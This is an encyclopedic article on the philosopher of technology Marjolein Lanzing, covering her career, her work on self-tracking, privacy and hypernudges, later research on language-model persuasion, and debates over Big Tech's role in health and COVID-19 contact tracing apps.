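# The career and work of Marjolein Lanzing, philosopher of technology

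## Lanzing's career from Amsterdam to Eindhoven, Nijmegen and back

Marjolein Lanzing is a Dutch philosopher of technology and an assistant professor at the University of Amsterdam. She works on the ethical and political problems that digital technologies raise, mainly privacy, surveillance, online manipulation and discrimination by algorithms. She first studied self-tracking, which means recording one's own body and behaviour with apps and wearable devices. She then studied how companies such as Google and Apple entered health care, and later turned to facial recognition and algorithms that predict fraud or crime.

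The University of Amsterdam's profile *Dr. M. (Marjolein) Lanzing MA MSc* describes her as concerned with what such technologies mean for people's understanding of themselves and their relationships, and whether people can still lead autonomous and just lives in a democratic society. Her early work is mostly about the self and its relationships. Justice became prominent later, and the change roughly follows her moves between universities.

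### Amsterdam and Eindhoven

According to the 4TU Centre for Ethics and Technology's page *Marjolein Lanzing*, Lanzing took a research master's in philosophy, cum laude, and an MSc in Conflict Resolution and Governance at the University of Amsterdam. (A research master's is the Dutch degree for students who are thinking of a doctorate.) She also worked as editorial assistant of *Philosophical Explorations*, a journal for the philosophy of mind and action. That field includes the dispute over what makes a decision a person's own, a theme that recurs in her later writing.

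Lanzing did her doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology, in the department of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences and the 4TU Centre for Ethics and Technology. The centre is run jointly by four Dutch universities with a technical profile (Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen), and for doctoral candidates it is mainly a community with shared courses. Jordi Viader Guerrero, who took one of these courses some years after Lanzing's time, recalls in a conversation on the centre's website that he had given little thought to what it means to do philosophy inside a technical university. He came to see the question as fundamental to his research and found that others at the centre were already discussing it.

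*Marjolein Lanzing*, published by the Amsterdam art platform Framer Framed while she was still a doctoral student, gives the working title of her thesis as "The Transparent Self: Identity and Relationships in a Digital Age". It describes her plan to interpret changing norms of privacy in light of a changing meaning of the self. The final subtitle replaced "a digital age" with "the age of the quantified self", a narrower phrase that refers to self-tracking.

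In January 2016, Lanzing presented *The Transparent Self* (2016) on a panel about philosophy and privacy at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection Conference in Brussels. In December, she presented *Hypernudge or Hyperpush?* (2016) in Groningen. "Hypernudge" is the legal scholar Karen Yeung's word for a prompt that algorithms tailor to each user and adjust in real time. By the end of the year, Lanzing was therefore examining how companies use personal data to steer people's choices, as well as the disclosure of that data.

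Eindhoven awarded Lanzing her doctorate on 11 December 2019. The university's entry for her thesis, *The transparent self* (2019), lists Anthonie Meijers and Beate Roessler as *promotores*, the professors formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and Philip Nickel as co-supervisor.

Meijers is a philosopher of technology who edited the handbook *Philosophy of Technology and Engineering Sciences* (2009). Roessler, who wrote *The Value of Privacy* (2005), is a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, so Lanzing kept a tie to Amsterdam throughout her Eindhoven years. Nickel works on trust, agency and human reliance, particularly in technology and medicine. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he asks when people have reason to trust a technology while they are vulnerable and know little about it. This question applies to someone who wears a fitness band and assumes that her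 data will be handled as a doctor would handle it. Of the three, Roessler most clearly influenced the content of Lanzing's work, since Lanzing adopted her account of why privacy matters.

TU Eindhoven marked the defence with a news item, *Life in a time of the quantified self*. It summarises her thesis that apps promise users better control over themselves and their relationships, while the companies behind the apps earn money from the data at the users' expense. According to the item, Lanzing starts from empirical material about particular products, among them Instagram, Tinder, Fitbit and the menstruation app Maya, and connects it to much older philosophical principles, which she wants to make usable again for present conditions. This method is fairly conservative, and it makes a good part of her case depend on what the inherited concepts mean.

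Lanzing has also held a research fellowship with the social sciences faculty and the Human Rights Centre at the University of Ottawa. Her Amsterdam profile does not include the year.

### Autonomy, informational privacy and self-tracking

Lanzing uses "autonomy" to mean living by choices, values and reasons that one recognises as one's own. A woman who gives up sugar because she has thought about her health and decided that it matters more to her than dessert acts autonomously. If someone had instead arranged for her to see only alarming stories about sugar, she might eat the same meals, but her reasons would be partly someone else's.

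People can be autonomous without deciding in isolation, and Lanzing accepts that partners, friends and communities supply many of the values people live by. But a person also needs some self-control and reasonably accurate information about herself to carry out her own plans.

Informational privacy is control over who has access to information about oneself, and how much. The definition goes back to the American scholar Alan Westin, whose *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) treats privacy as deciding when, how and to what extent others learn about us. Westin included groups and institutions as well as individuals.

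Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. A patient who tells her doctor about a drinking problem keeps her privacy, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer. Likewise, a runner who posts her heart rate publicly has lost no privacy, provided she knew what she was doing. Self-tracking is therefore an awkward case for privacy theorists. Users willingly share a lot of data, so a critic has to show that they did not really control where it went.

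Westin's definition does not by itself explain why such control matters. In *The Value of Privacy*, Roessler argues that people value privacy because they need it to be autonomous. On her account, a person behaves differently towards her doctor, her employer and her sister, and can do so only if she has a fair idea of what each of them knows about her. If she is wrong about what they know, she bases her choices on a false picture of her situation. If she suspects that someone else is watching, she starts to adjust her behaviour to that person. In both cases she no longer decides for herself how she appears to others, and Roessler thinks that people need that freedom to work out how they want to live.

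Lanzing adopts this argument, and it affects what she counts as harm. In her view, a breach of privacy can wrong people who have lost neither money nor a job, because it damages their ability to run their own lives. Her position therefore depends heavily on the link between privacy and autonomy. A reader who believes that people can live perfectly self-directed lives under observation will be less troubled than Lanzing is by most of the practices she describes.

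Self-tracking means recording one's body and behaviour with apps or wearable devices, usually to change that behaviour. People count their steps, log their meals, time their sleep or follow their menstrual cycle. Many have no larger idea in mind, but others belong to the Quantified Self movement, to which the subtitle of Lanzing's thesis alludes. Kevin Kelly and Gary Wolf founded the movement in 2007, and its slogan is "self-knowledge through numbers".

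If autonomy depends partly on self-control and accurate information about oneself, then a device that provides both ought to make its wearer more autonomous. But the device commonly sends its measurements to the company that made it, and the wearer may have little idea who sees them after that. Lanzing's doctoral work grew out of this conflict between knowing more about oneself and controlling what others know, both of which seem to serve autonomy.

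### A neighbouring programme

In January 2020, three weeks after Lanzing's defence, Dutch ethicists of technology began Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a research programme planned to run for ten years. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds it with a Gravitation grant, according to the University of Twente's *ESDIT*. All four universities of the 4TU Centre take part, along with Leiden, Utrecht and Utrecht's medical centre.

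TU Delft's project description, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, starts from the claim that technologies such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology change society and also unsettle the concepts people use to judge those changes, like autonomy. On this view, ethicists have to rethink these concepts and cannot simply apply them.

Neither Lanzing's Amsterdam profile nor her page at the 4TU Centre mentions the programme, although its subject is close to hers and she had spent years in Eindhoven. By the programme's first spring she was working in Nijmegen, at a university outside the consortium. Her nearest connection to it is Naomi Jacobs, who is on Twente's list of project members and wrote an introductory chapter on the philosophy of technology with Lanzing and Marthe Stevens in 2023.

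Her approach also differs from ESDiT's in emphasis. According to Eindhoven's summary of the thesis, she revives established principles and applies them to new products, whereas the ESDiT researchers start from the suspicion that new technologies may have put the principles themselves in doubt. This difference is easy to overstate, since reviving a concept usually changes it a little.

### Nijmegen

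Lanzing next worked as a postdoctoral researcher in the department of Philosophy, Theology and Religious Studies at Radboud University in Nijmegen. She held this post by 20 May 2020, when Studium Generale Eindhoven, the lecture and events programme of Eindhoven's university, published a video interview with her, *Your life back with a corona app*. In it she discussed whether people should embrace digital technologies to fight COVID-19.

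She worked at iHub, Radboud's interdisciplinary centre for research on digitalization and society. Its full name appears in two versions on Radboud University's staff page *Dr H.K. Schraffenberger (Hanna)*: the text refers to a research hub on "security, privacy, and data governance", and the job title to a hub for "Digitalization and Society". According to iHub, its members come from the humanities, the social sciences, engineering and the natural sciences, and include a group of software developers and designers who build prototypes. Lanzing had been a philosopher in an engineering department at Eindhoven, whereas iHub's purpose was to bring disciplines together.

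She worked there on Digital Good, a project that Tamar Sharon led with European Research Council funding. Sharon co-directs iHub and works across philosophy of technology, science and technology studies, and critical data studies. Radboud University's *Prof. T. Sharon (Tamar)* lists self-tracking and the Quantified Self in her earlier research, a subject she shared with Lanzing.

Digital Good dealt with the "Googlization of health", the move of large consumer technology companies into medicine and health research. The team included Marthe Stevens, co-author of the 2023 chapter, and studied collaborations between these companies and health researchers and professionals, according to Radboud University's page on her, *Dr M.J. Stevens (Marthe)*. According to the 4TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, Lanzing asked what partnerships between public bodies and technology companies mean for solidarity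 and the common good. These questions are about institutions, whereas her thesis had started from the individual user and that user's relationships.

The pandemic gave the project an urgent case to study, because Google and Apple contributed to the smartphone apps that European governments hoped would trace infections. Lanzing published on contact tracing apps in 2020 and 2021. She also joined a large group of researchers, including Sharon, who interviewed people in nine European countries. The University of Amsterdam lists her as a co-author of two of the group's articles, one on people's moral positions towards contact tracing apps (2022) and one on solidarity during the pandemic (2023). According to her profile there, empirical research and work with other disciplines are inseparable from her philosophy. The interview studies are the clearest example, although she was one of more than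 a dozen authors.

### Return to Amsterdam

Lanzing returned to the University of Amsterdam as assistant professor of philosophy of technology between May 2020 and December 2021. Studium Generale Eindhoven still introduced her as a postdoc in Nijmegen in May 2020. In December 2021, the University of Amsterdam used her new title when it announced an online talk by Sharon on the Googlization of health. The talk was about the weakness of criticizing it as only a privacy problem or only a commercial one, an argument that is important to Lanzing's work after the thesis.

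The registration address belonged to the Platform for the Ethics and Politics of Technology, which Lanzing helps organise. The platform is based in Amsterdam's philosophy department but is open to scholars from every faculty, according to the university's vacancy notice *assistant professor in philosophy of technology and politics*.

She works in the Faculty of Humanities, in a group for philosophy and public affairs. Since 2025 she has held a Veni grant, an NWO award for early-career researchers, for a project on surveillance algorithms and structural injustice that runs until 2029. She also sits on the board of the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, as she already did in Nijmegen. According to PublicSpaces' 2026 conference profile *Marjolein Lanzing*, she is writing a popular science book for the publisher De Bezige Bij.

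## Self-tracking, privacy and the steering of choices

Lanzing set out the main arguments of her doctoral years in two journal articles on self-tracking. *The Transparent Self* (2016) is about where people's data goes after a device records it. *"Strongly Recommended"* (online 2018, print 2019) is about how companies use that data to influence the people it came from. Her dissertation extends the argument to dating apps and social media.

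### Self-control through disclosure

Lanzing accepts the claim by makers of fitness trackers that measuring oneself can strengthen autonomy. One of her examples is a woman with Parkinson's disease who spoke at a Quantified Self conference in Amsterdam in 2015. The woman had been in and out of hospitals for much of her life. When she began bringing her own measurements to her neurologist, she gained more say over the doses of her medication.

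Commercial trackers, however, strengthen self-control largely by getting people to disclose more data or share it with a larger audience. Lanzing uses Fitbit and Strava as her cases. Users can wear the devices day and night, even in water, and those who take them off feel that their record has a gap. Strava turns a solitary run into a competition with leaderboards and badges, which gives runners a reason to log every run. Both companies also offer groups in which friends or strangers can check on a user's progress.

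The Quantified Self movement encourages the same habit, and speakers at its meetings have talked about their depression, dreams and diaries. Lanzing acknowledges that many users share nothing, but the manufacturer can still pass their data to brokers, insurers or employers, within limits it largely sets itself in its privacy policy. Lanzing calls the result decontextualization, meaning that information leaves the social setting in which someone shared it and the boundaries between settings blur.

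Her remaining premise, taken from Roessler, is that autonomy requires control over how one presents oneself in each setting. Lanzing illustrates it with a teenager whose best friend secretly reads her diary and tells their classmates its contents. The girl goes on talking to her classmates as though they knew nothing, and so misjudges her situation. Someone whose heart rate and location reach unknown companies has the same problem, but unlike the girl, she could not even identify who has her information.

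Lanzing concludes that self-tracking often undermines the autonomy it promises to strengthen. She objects to trackers as companies currently design and sell them, not to measuring oneself. The woman with Parkinson's chose to share her data with a doctor, who had a duty of confidentiality, and so gave up no privacy. Lanzing wants devices that let users decide in detail who receives which data, and delete or anonymise the rest. She is less convincing on how to weigh the gain in self-control against the loss of privacy. She treats the loss as more fundamental, but gives little reason for a man who has finally brought his weight under control, and who might disagree, to accept this.

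### Why a tracker is not a diary

Enthusiasts often describe self-tracking as a digital form of keeping a diary. Historically, many people wrote diaries for others to read, and Lanzing accepts the view that every diary has an addressee. She therefore does not object to the comparison on the grounds that diaries are private.

It matters to Lanzing that diarists choose who reads their diary, what they write about and how they describe it. A tracker's designers decide what it measures, and its wearer cannot be sure who will see the measurements. A diarist can therefore read her diary aloud to her family and keep her privacy, while someone who wears a step counter may lose privacy without telling anyone the results.

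The comparison can also mislead users about their legal position. Doctors sometimes ask patients to keep a diary of their meals, moods or pain, and confidentiality rules protect what the patients hand over. Lanzing thinks people who see their fitness band as a medical diary expect the same protection from its manufacturer, which may have few of a doctor's duties.

### Charles and his employer

Lanzing tests her argument on an invented case. Charles's employer gives him a wearable device as playful encouragement to live more healthily, and offers free health insurance in return. Charles assumes his medical data will stay with him or go to his doctor. But his employer reads the data, discovers he is diabetic, worries about the cost and starts looking for a pretext to fire him.

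Until Charles finds out, he acts on a false belief about who is watching. Lanzing relies here on the philosopher Stanley Benn, who argued that spying on a person deceives him about his world and so frustrates his attempt to choose rationally. If Charles had known, he might not have used the device.

If the employee finds out, he can stop tracking, restrict what the device records, or cheat by letting someone else wear it. Whichever he chooses, he is now reacting to his employer and has begun to look at his own body and habits as his employer would. Lanzing adds that a promise not to look would hardly help, because the employer could break it at any time.

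The threatened dismissal makes the case persuasive but also a poor test. Lanzing says in a note that she wants to expose a trend that often causes no demonstrable harm, and losing a job is a demonstrable harm. A better test would be an employer who reads the data, learns about the diabetes and does nothing. On Lanzing's account, this employer still wrongs Charles, although many readers will feel the wrong less strongly. Employers also have power over their staff that a watchmaker does not have over its customers. The case therefore supports her argument better when an employer or insurer receives the data than when someone has bought a watch in a shop.

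### From nudges to hypernudges

In the second article, Lanzing turns from how people are watched to how their choices are steered. She starts with the nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people predictably without removing options or changing economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea popular in 2008. Red arrows pointing to a staircase, for example, lead people to take the lift less often but leave them free to take it.

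Critics object that nudges can be manipulative, since they often work without people noticing. Thaler replied in 2015 with three criteria for a good nudge. It should be transparent and never misleading, it should be easy to opt out of, preferably with one click, and there should be good reason to believe that the behaviour it encourages will make the person better off. Lanzing accepts these criteria for the sake of argument and asks whether nudges that use personal data could meet them.

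Such nudges work differently from arrows on a floor. Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compared a speed bump with Google Maps. A driver who ignores the bump only gets a jolt. If she ignores an instruction from Google Maps, the software immediately calculates a new one from her position and the traffic. According to Yeung, the company behind such a system uses the data to refine what that user sees next, can store them for other purposes, and uses trends across all users to change what each of them sees. A speed bump also slows only a car or two at a time, while a change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

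Lanzing identifies three features of hypernudges. Dynamism means that the system personalises and rearranges a user's options in real time. Predictive capacity means that its algorithms learn from past behaviour what the user is likely to do. Hiddenness, which Lanzing considers the most important, means that users do not notice the steering or the commercial motives behind it.

Hiddenness conflicts with Thaler's demand for transparency. It also makes his welfare criterion hard to check, because a user who does not know what the company wants cannot tell whether its advice is good for her. All three features make it harder to opt out. Personalised prompts are more persuasive, people cannot decline prompts they do not notice, and often they can avoid them only by leaving the service.

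Lanzing also objects that hypernudges remove options, since a user may see only ten posts out of a hundred. But by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge does not remove options, so her objection may well be right but applies to something stronger than nudging. At one point she herself suggests that the practice might even amount to coercion.

### Decisional privacy

Lanzing revives the concept of decisional privacy, protection against unwanted interference in one's decisions and actions, to explain what is wrong with hypernudges. American legal writers have mostly applied the concept to intimate choices about marriage, children and reproduction. Lanzing adopts Roessler's broader version, which includes everyday behaviour and ways of life.

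On this view, people interfere when they comment on, interpret or try to change someone's choices in ways that person has not invited and could not reasonably expect. The same remark can be acceptable from one person and intrusive from another. For example, a partner may comment on how you raise your children, but your boss should not.

Lanzing uses an example about alcohol to argue that decisional privacy is needed as a concept separate from autonomy. An app advises a woman to drink less and recommends some self-help books, a few nearby doctors and several insurance policies. She can ignore all of it, so she has not lost her autonomy. But a company with something to sell has intervened in a decision about her health, where she did not expect it, and she does not know how or why the app chose its recommendations. Lanzing counts this as a violation of decisional privacy. The concept lets Lanzing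 object to an intrusion before it has done lasting damage, and ask who is intruding and in what setting.

If watches recommend insurance for long enough, people will come to expect it, and on a literal reading of Lanzing's appeal to expectations, it will no longer be a violation. She therefore needs a standard for reasonable expectations that does not simply follow current habits, but she says little about what that standard would be.

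Self-tracking can link informational and decisional privacy through a feedback loop. Suppose a watch records that a woman skipped her run on Monday. The software compares her with similar users, predicts that she will respond to a message in the early evening, and sends one on Tuesday. She goes running, the watch records it, and the next message is slightly better timed. Each time, the company learns something about her decisions, which raises a question of informational privacy, and uses it to influence her next decision, which raises a question of decisional privacy. Lanzing follows the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops and his colleagues in concluding that violating either kind of privacy often involves violating the other.

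The loop can also go wrong because it draws on data about "people like you". A runner whose route passes through a postcode with poor public health might receive alarming warnings, or an insurer might reject her. Knowing about the loop can also change behaviour. Lanzing imagines an employer who asks an employee why his location data show him out in Amsterdam at two in the morning. Someone who expects that question may decide to stay at home.

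### Three objections and her replies

Lanzing considers the objection that users make a fair trade, giving up data in return for help with their goals. She replies that a technology can never truly support autonomy while it violates both kinds of privacy, and that nearly all commercially viable trackers earn money from data. "Never" is too strong, because a man who stops drinking with the help of a commercial app has gained control over his life, whatever the company did with his records. He may well have wanted the coaching, too, since Lanzing herself says that most people wear trackers for the personalised feedback. But he did not ask for coaching in the company's interest. Her reply works if she limits it to cases where that interest shapes the advice without the user's knowledge.

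Lanzing also responds to the objection that users consented. She argues that consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and that users cannot know this when practices are hidden and policies keep changing. Larger corporations also take over start-ups, together with their data. Her later example of Fitbit supports this argument. When Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy the company, people who had agreed to give their data to a maker of wristbands faced the prospect of a very different recipient. This reply is the best of the three, but it shows only that consent fails under current conditions. It leaves open whether a device that asked clear questions at the right moments could obtain consent properly.

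Finally, people could stop using the device. Lanzing points out that alternatives cost money and that employers and insurers increasingly push trackers on people. Neither point applies to a customer who bought her watch freely and could sell it tomorrow. In her case, Lanzing answers that telling individuals to opt out makes them responsible for a political problem. That is a claim about who should solve the problem, so one can accept it and still think the customer would be wise to sell the watch.

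### Sax on manipulation and Mills on nudging

Roessler also supervised Marijn Sax's Amsterdam dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021). Sax studied much the same apps but decided against privacy as his main concept. He thinks that critics have a "privacy reflex" of asking about privacy first whenever a service collects data. He considers privacy a secondary problem because protecting it can cut off the data that manipulation relies on, but does not explain what is wrong with manipulating people.

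Sax defines manipulation as deliberately interfering with someone's decision-making to make her serve the manipulator's ends, by targeting her weaknesses in a way she is not meant to see fully. He looks for it in the relationship an app builds with its users over months, because many health apps are free at first and earn money only if people keep returning and eventually pay. Focusing on manipulation also has a legal advantage, because European law on unfair commercial practices already forbids misleading and aggressive selling, and Sax argues that regulators could apply it to manipulative apps.

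Sax answers Lanzing in a footnote, where he agrees that decisional privacy can begin to address the problem but considers a theory of manipulation and autonomy more comprehensive. His main criticism is much stronger against informational privacy, since decisional privacy is already about interference. Decisional privacy and manipulation also cover different cases. An insurer that openly and repeatedly comments on a customer's weight does not manipulate her, but it does intrude on her decisions. Lanzing can explain that wrong more easily than Sax can. Sax has the better explanation when an app exploits a known weakness, because we object to the method and would object to it even if a friend used it.

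The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, examined Lanzing's three features from the standpoint of behavioural science. He found that hypernudges differ from other nudges in how fast they change and how many streams of data they use. He therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Personalisation alone does not distinguish a hypernudge, because it can be done with much simpler tools. American schools have used little more than a short script to send students text messages about financial aid that varied with how far each student had got with the application.

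Mills is sceptical that hiddenness sets hypernudges apart. Several experiments have found that ordinary nudges still work when people know about them, and he thinks Lanzing's worry about concealed motives applies to nudging in general. He did not know of any study of transparent hypernudges, so the question remained open. If he is right, the feature Lanzing ranks highest does the least to distinguish hypernudges from ordinary nudges, though it could still be what makes many hypernudges wrong.

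Mills strengthens her case about opting out. He points out that a hypernudging system responds to each refusal with another nudge until the user gives in or leaves, whereas a driver can simply pass a speed bump and drive on. He calls this the burden of avoidance. Users also carry a burden of understanding, because they cannot easily work out why they see what they see, and a burden of experimentation, because the system has to try things on them to learn. Persistence becomes a problem when the company chooses the goal, but drivers want Google Maps to keep correcting them because they chose the destination themselves.

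### Dating apps and personal relationships

Lanzing's articles mostly describe a person and a device. In her dissertation, whose subtitle includes the words "changing selves and relationships", she also asks what happens between people when a company runs the place where they meet.

Tinder is her clearest example. According to TU Eindhoven, she describes how the app puts some users in a separate category with few matches, which they can leave only by paying. In *The drawbacks of the digital era*, an interview in the university magazine Cursor, she said that Tinder's real interest is personal data, which help it sell advertisements and subscriptions. A user in the separate category may conclude that nobody finds him attractive, when the company has shown him to few people. He then has a false picture of how others see him, much as Charles had a false picture of his own situation. The practice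 also goes beyond nudging as Thaler and Sunstein define it, because it withholds options and attaches a price to them.

Lanzing told Cursor about related research on Instagram that she did as a postdoc. Girls watched one another closely, noting who liked what, and sent each other photographs for approval before posting them. Meanwhile, advertisers promoted stereotypes to the users most likely to respond. Pressure from friends and pressure from companies are hard to tell apart in such a setting.

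She also asked whether personal data should be for sale at all. Nobody minds a baker selling bread, she said, but most people think that trading organs is wrong. Many people would object to the sale of a kidney even by a willing seller, so the comparison shows that consent may not settle the matter, though it does not show that data resemble organs.

### Does personalised persuasion work?

Yeung called hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful", and Lanzing largely agreed. She cited research in which tailored health messages changed behaviour more than general ones, but she also wrote that most self-tracking technology was still at an early stage. Her claims about its power were therefore partly predictions. Language models have since made it easy to write a different message for every reader, and researchers have begun to measure how much this tailoring adds.

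Personalisation has so far added less to the persuasiveness of language models than one might expect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 19 language models discussed political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts added up to 27 per cent. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The models persuaded by supplying a great deal of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

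Results elsewhere are mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans short appeals for cancer charities, some of them tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored appeals beat generic ones in the second of two experiments but not in the first. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of reader did worse, which matters for hypernudges because they depend on guesses about people that will sometimes be wrong. The evidence is also thin, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

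These experiments used fixed traits or single conversations, whereas a hypernudge reacts to a person from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what Lanzing had in mind. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot, which in some conversations secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had these signals. They moved towards its position in 53 per cent of the conversations with sensing, compared with 26 per cent of those without.

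Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing, and the advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points. This seems to support Lanzing against Mills on hiddenness, though fatigue or practice might explain the drop, because the disclosure always came at the same point. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure changed how far sensing shifted people's opinions. The chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may have contributed to the effect. With 24 participants, the study gives reason to take the prediction seriously but does not confirm it.

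Lanzing's argument depends less on strong effects than Yeung's language suggests, because an intrusion can violate decisional privacy even if it fails to change anyone's mind. The threat to autonomy, however, grows with the power of the steering. If most of the persuasive effect comes from generic messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, then keeping personal data from companies will protect people less than privacy advocates hope. That supports both Sax's decision to start from manipulation and Lanzing's insistence that informational privacy is not enough.

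## Big Tech in health and the dispute over privacy

Lanzing's early articles discussed fitness bands, whose makers sold mainly to consumers. Much larger technology companies have since begun to work with hospitals, universities and health services. Medical researchers at Yale and Stanford have run studies with Apple's ResearchKit, software that collects data through participants' iPhones. Verily, the life sciences company of Google's parent Alphabet, joined Radboud's university medical centre in a study of Parkinson's disease. Britain's National Health Service made its advice available to people at home through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

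Sharon calls this the Googlization of health. In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021), she argues that critics leave out a good deal when they describe it, as they usually do, as business intruding on medicine. Apple's managers talk about giving patients power over their data, and medical researchers welcome the companies for their technical skill. Some of this is sales talk. But critics who look only for a profit motive would miss that a company can change medicine without making money from it, for instance if hospitals come to treat illness mainly as a problem of managing data. Data experts would then have more say over what researchers study.

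The Digital Good project, which Lanzing joined in Nijmegen, examined such partnerships in Europe and the United States. According to *The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good*, the European Commission's account of the project on CORDIS, the team asked whether the companies would control access to valuable medical data and help set research agendas. Its cases included ResearchKit, the Parkinson's study, lobbying over European rules on health data, and contact tracing apps. In 2022 the team launched Sphere Transgression Watch, a website that tracks nine technology companies as they enter sectors such as education, agriculture and law.

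Lanzing's publications from the project are about the pandemic. Besides the two articles from the nine-country interviews, CORDIS lists one she wrote with Elisa Lievevrouw of KU Leuven and Lotje Siffels of Radboud University. She was also the sole author of a short essay on contact tracing apps.

### Protected data and dependent governments

In traditional contact tracing, a health worker interviews an infected person, identifies the people that person may have infected and tells them what to do. Early in 2020, governments hoped that phones could do part of this faster. On 10 April, Apple and Google announced that they would jointly provide an interface on which health authorities could build their apps.

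Sharon (2020) points out in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that the design met most of privacy experts' demands. Each phone sends out a random number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and replaces it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones store the numbers they receive. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, other phones receive the numbers her phone sent, check them against their own records, and warn their owners if there is a match. Because the matching happens on the phones, no central database shows who met whom. The system also does not need anyone's location.

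Experts disagreed about the privacy protection. Jaap-Henk Hoepman warned that Apple and Google were building a dormant capacity for mass surveillance into the phones' operating systems. Sharon leaves that dispute aside and asks what would still be wrong if the protection worked perfectly.

She argues that governments had to accept terms set by Apple and Google. Apple restricted background Bluetooth for apps outside the system, and a tracing app is of little use if it works only while open on the screen. The companies allowed one app per country and supported only systems that left the data on people's phones. According to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*, they also controlled which apps used the interface and how long it would operate in a region.

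France wanted a central database, and there were medical reasons for having one. Bluetooth can pick up a phone 30 metres away or on the other side of a wall. Some public health officials thought a central authority could filter out false alarms before people stopped heeding the warnings. Sharon cites reports that French officials asked the companies for a workaround, without success. France went ahead with its own system, and the media portrayed its government as caring less about privacy than Google and Apple did. Latvia adopted the companies' system, but a representative of its government complained of a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall". The rule that kept sensitive data from governments using the companies' system also prevented them from making a decision about public health themselves.

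Sharon draws on the American political philosopher Michael Walzer to explain what is wrong with this. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer divides social life into spheres such as health, education and politics, each with its own principles for distributing goods. Winning an election entitles a politician to office but not to better medical care. Walzer calls it tyranny when people convert an advantage in one sphere into power across the others. Sharon argues that Google and Apple earned their advantage in digital technology legitimately, but that the pandemic turned it into influence over health, where epidemiologists should have the authority, and over politics, where decision-makers should answer to voters. She calls this a sphere transgression.

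Attention to privacy can make these transgressions easier. If regulators ask only whether a company protects people's data, one that does may enter any sphere it likes. Sharon still considers privacy valuable, both in itself and for the sake of other things. She wants law and professional practice to set conditions for technology companies' entry into medicine, not to keep them out altogether.

### Lanzing on contact tracing

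In *Contact tracing apps* (2020), Lanzing also assumed that an app could be effective and secure, and asked what objections would remain. In the first of her three scenarios, officials promise anonymity and believe that this protects privacy. Lanzing thinks they have misunderstood privacy, which would let people keep their data from an organisation. Anonymity lets the organisation see data that people would rather withhold, as long as it does not know whose data they are.

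Anonymous data can also affect people's decisions. Lanzing borrows an example from Sax in which an app tells someone to stay inside because of anonymised data about the neighbourhood. The app uses information about a group to steer the behaviour of a person whom nobody has identified.

In the second scenario, Google and Apple supply the technology. Lanzing repeats Sharon's warning that citizens lose control over a part of society once it depends on such companies. In the third, an independent non-profit develops the app, but employers, schools or restaurants admit only people who use it. A government could truthfully call the app voluntary even if people needed it to keep their jobs. Lanzing therefore wanted governments to forbid this kind of pressure as well as refrain from coercion themselves.

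She also recommended that independent, non-commercial parties develop both the app and its underlying infrastructure. This was much harder to do, because the infrastructure included the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, whereas a health ministry could commission an app within months. Her recommendation would have ended the dependence, but no European government could have carried it out in 2020.

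Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels later questioned whether dependence fully explained the relationship. *It Takes Two to Techno-Tango* (2022) proposes that the European Union and the two companies shaped each other. The Commission published its first recommendation on tracing apps two days before Apple and Google's announcement. On 17 April it advised against using location data and judged that decentralised storage best fitted European data protection law. About 300 scientists then endorsed the companies' approach in a joint statement. On this reading, Europe's strict rules had pushed the companies towards a privacy-friendly design, and European institutions then helped to make that design the standard.

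The dates only partly support this. Apple and Google cannot have designed their system in the two days after the Commission's recommendation, and the Commission's more specific advice came a week after they had announced the system. Older European law and the European academics whose protocol resembled the final system are more plausible influences. But the article relies on public documents, which cannot show why the companies' engineers chose as they did. Lanzing and colleagues propose the idea tentatively and concede that one may wonder whether governments had a real alternative.

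They make a better point when they ask why European institutions judged the system mainly by its compliance with data protection law and gave less weight to democratic control over technology. Public bodies were responsible for that choice, which is a good example of the narrow attention to privacy that worries Sharon. The project as a whole reached a similar view. According to Radboud University's *Digital Good*, blaming the companies alone is too simple, because policymakers and medical professionals often invite them in.

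### Solidarity in nine countries

Politicians often presented the apps, like other pandemic measures, as a matter of solidarity. In *Solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), Kieslich, Fiske and colleagues, including Lanzing and Sharon, studied what people actually did for one another. They drew on 643 interviews in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, German-speaking Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They interviewed participants in April and May 2020 and again in October. They left the word "solidarity" out of their questions so that people would not simply give the expected answers.

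They defined solidarity as any practice in which people accept a burden to help others whom they see as similar to themselves in some relevant way. It can occur between individuals, within groups, or through institutions such as public health insurance. In spring, interviewees talked a great deal about the first two. People shopped for elderly neighbours and set up telephone rotas for those who lived alone. Some broke the rules to help, like the Belgian interviewee who had a lonely friend over for dinner every day although visits were forbidden.

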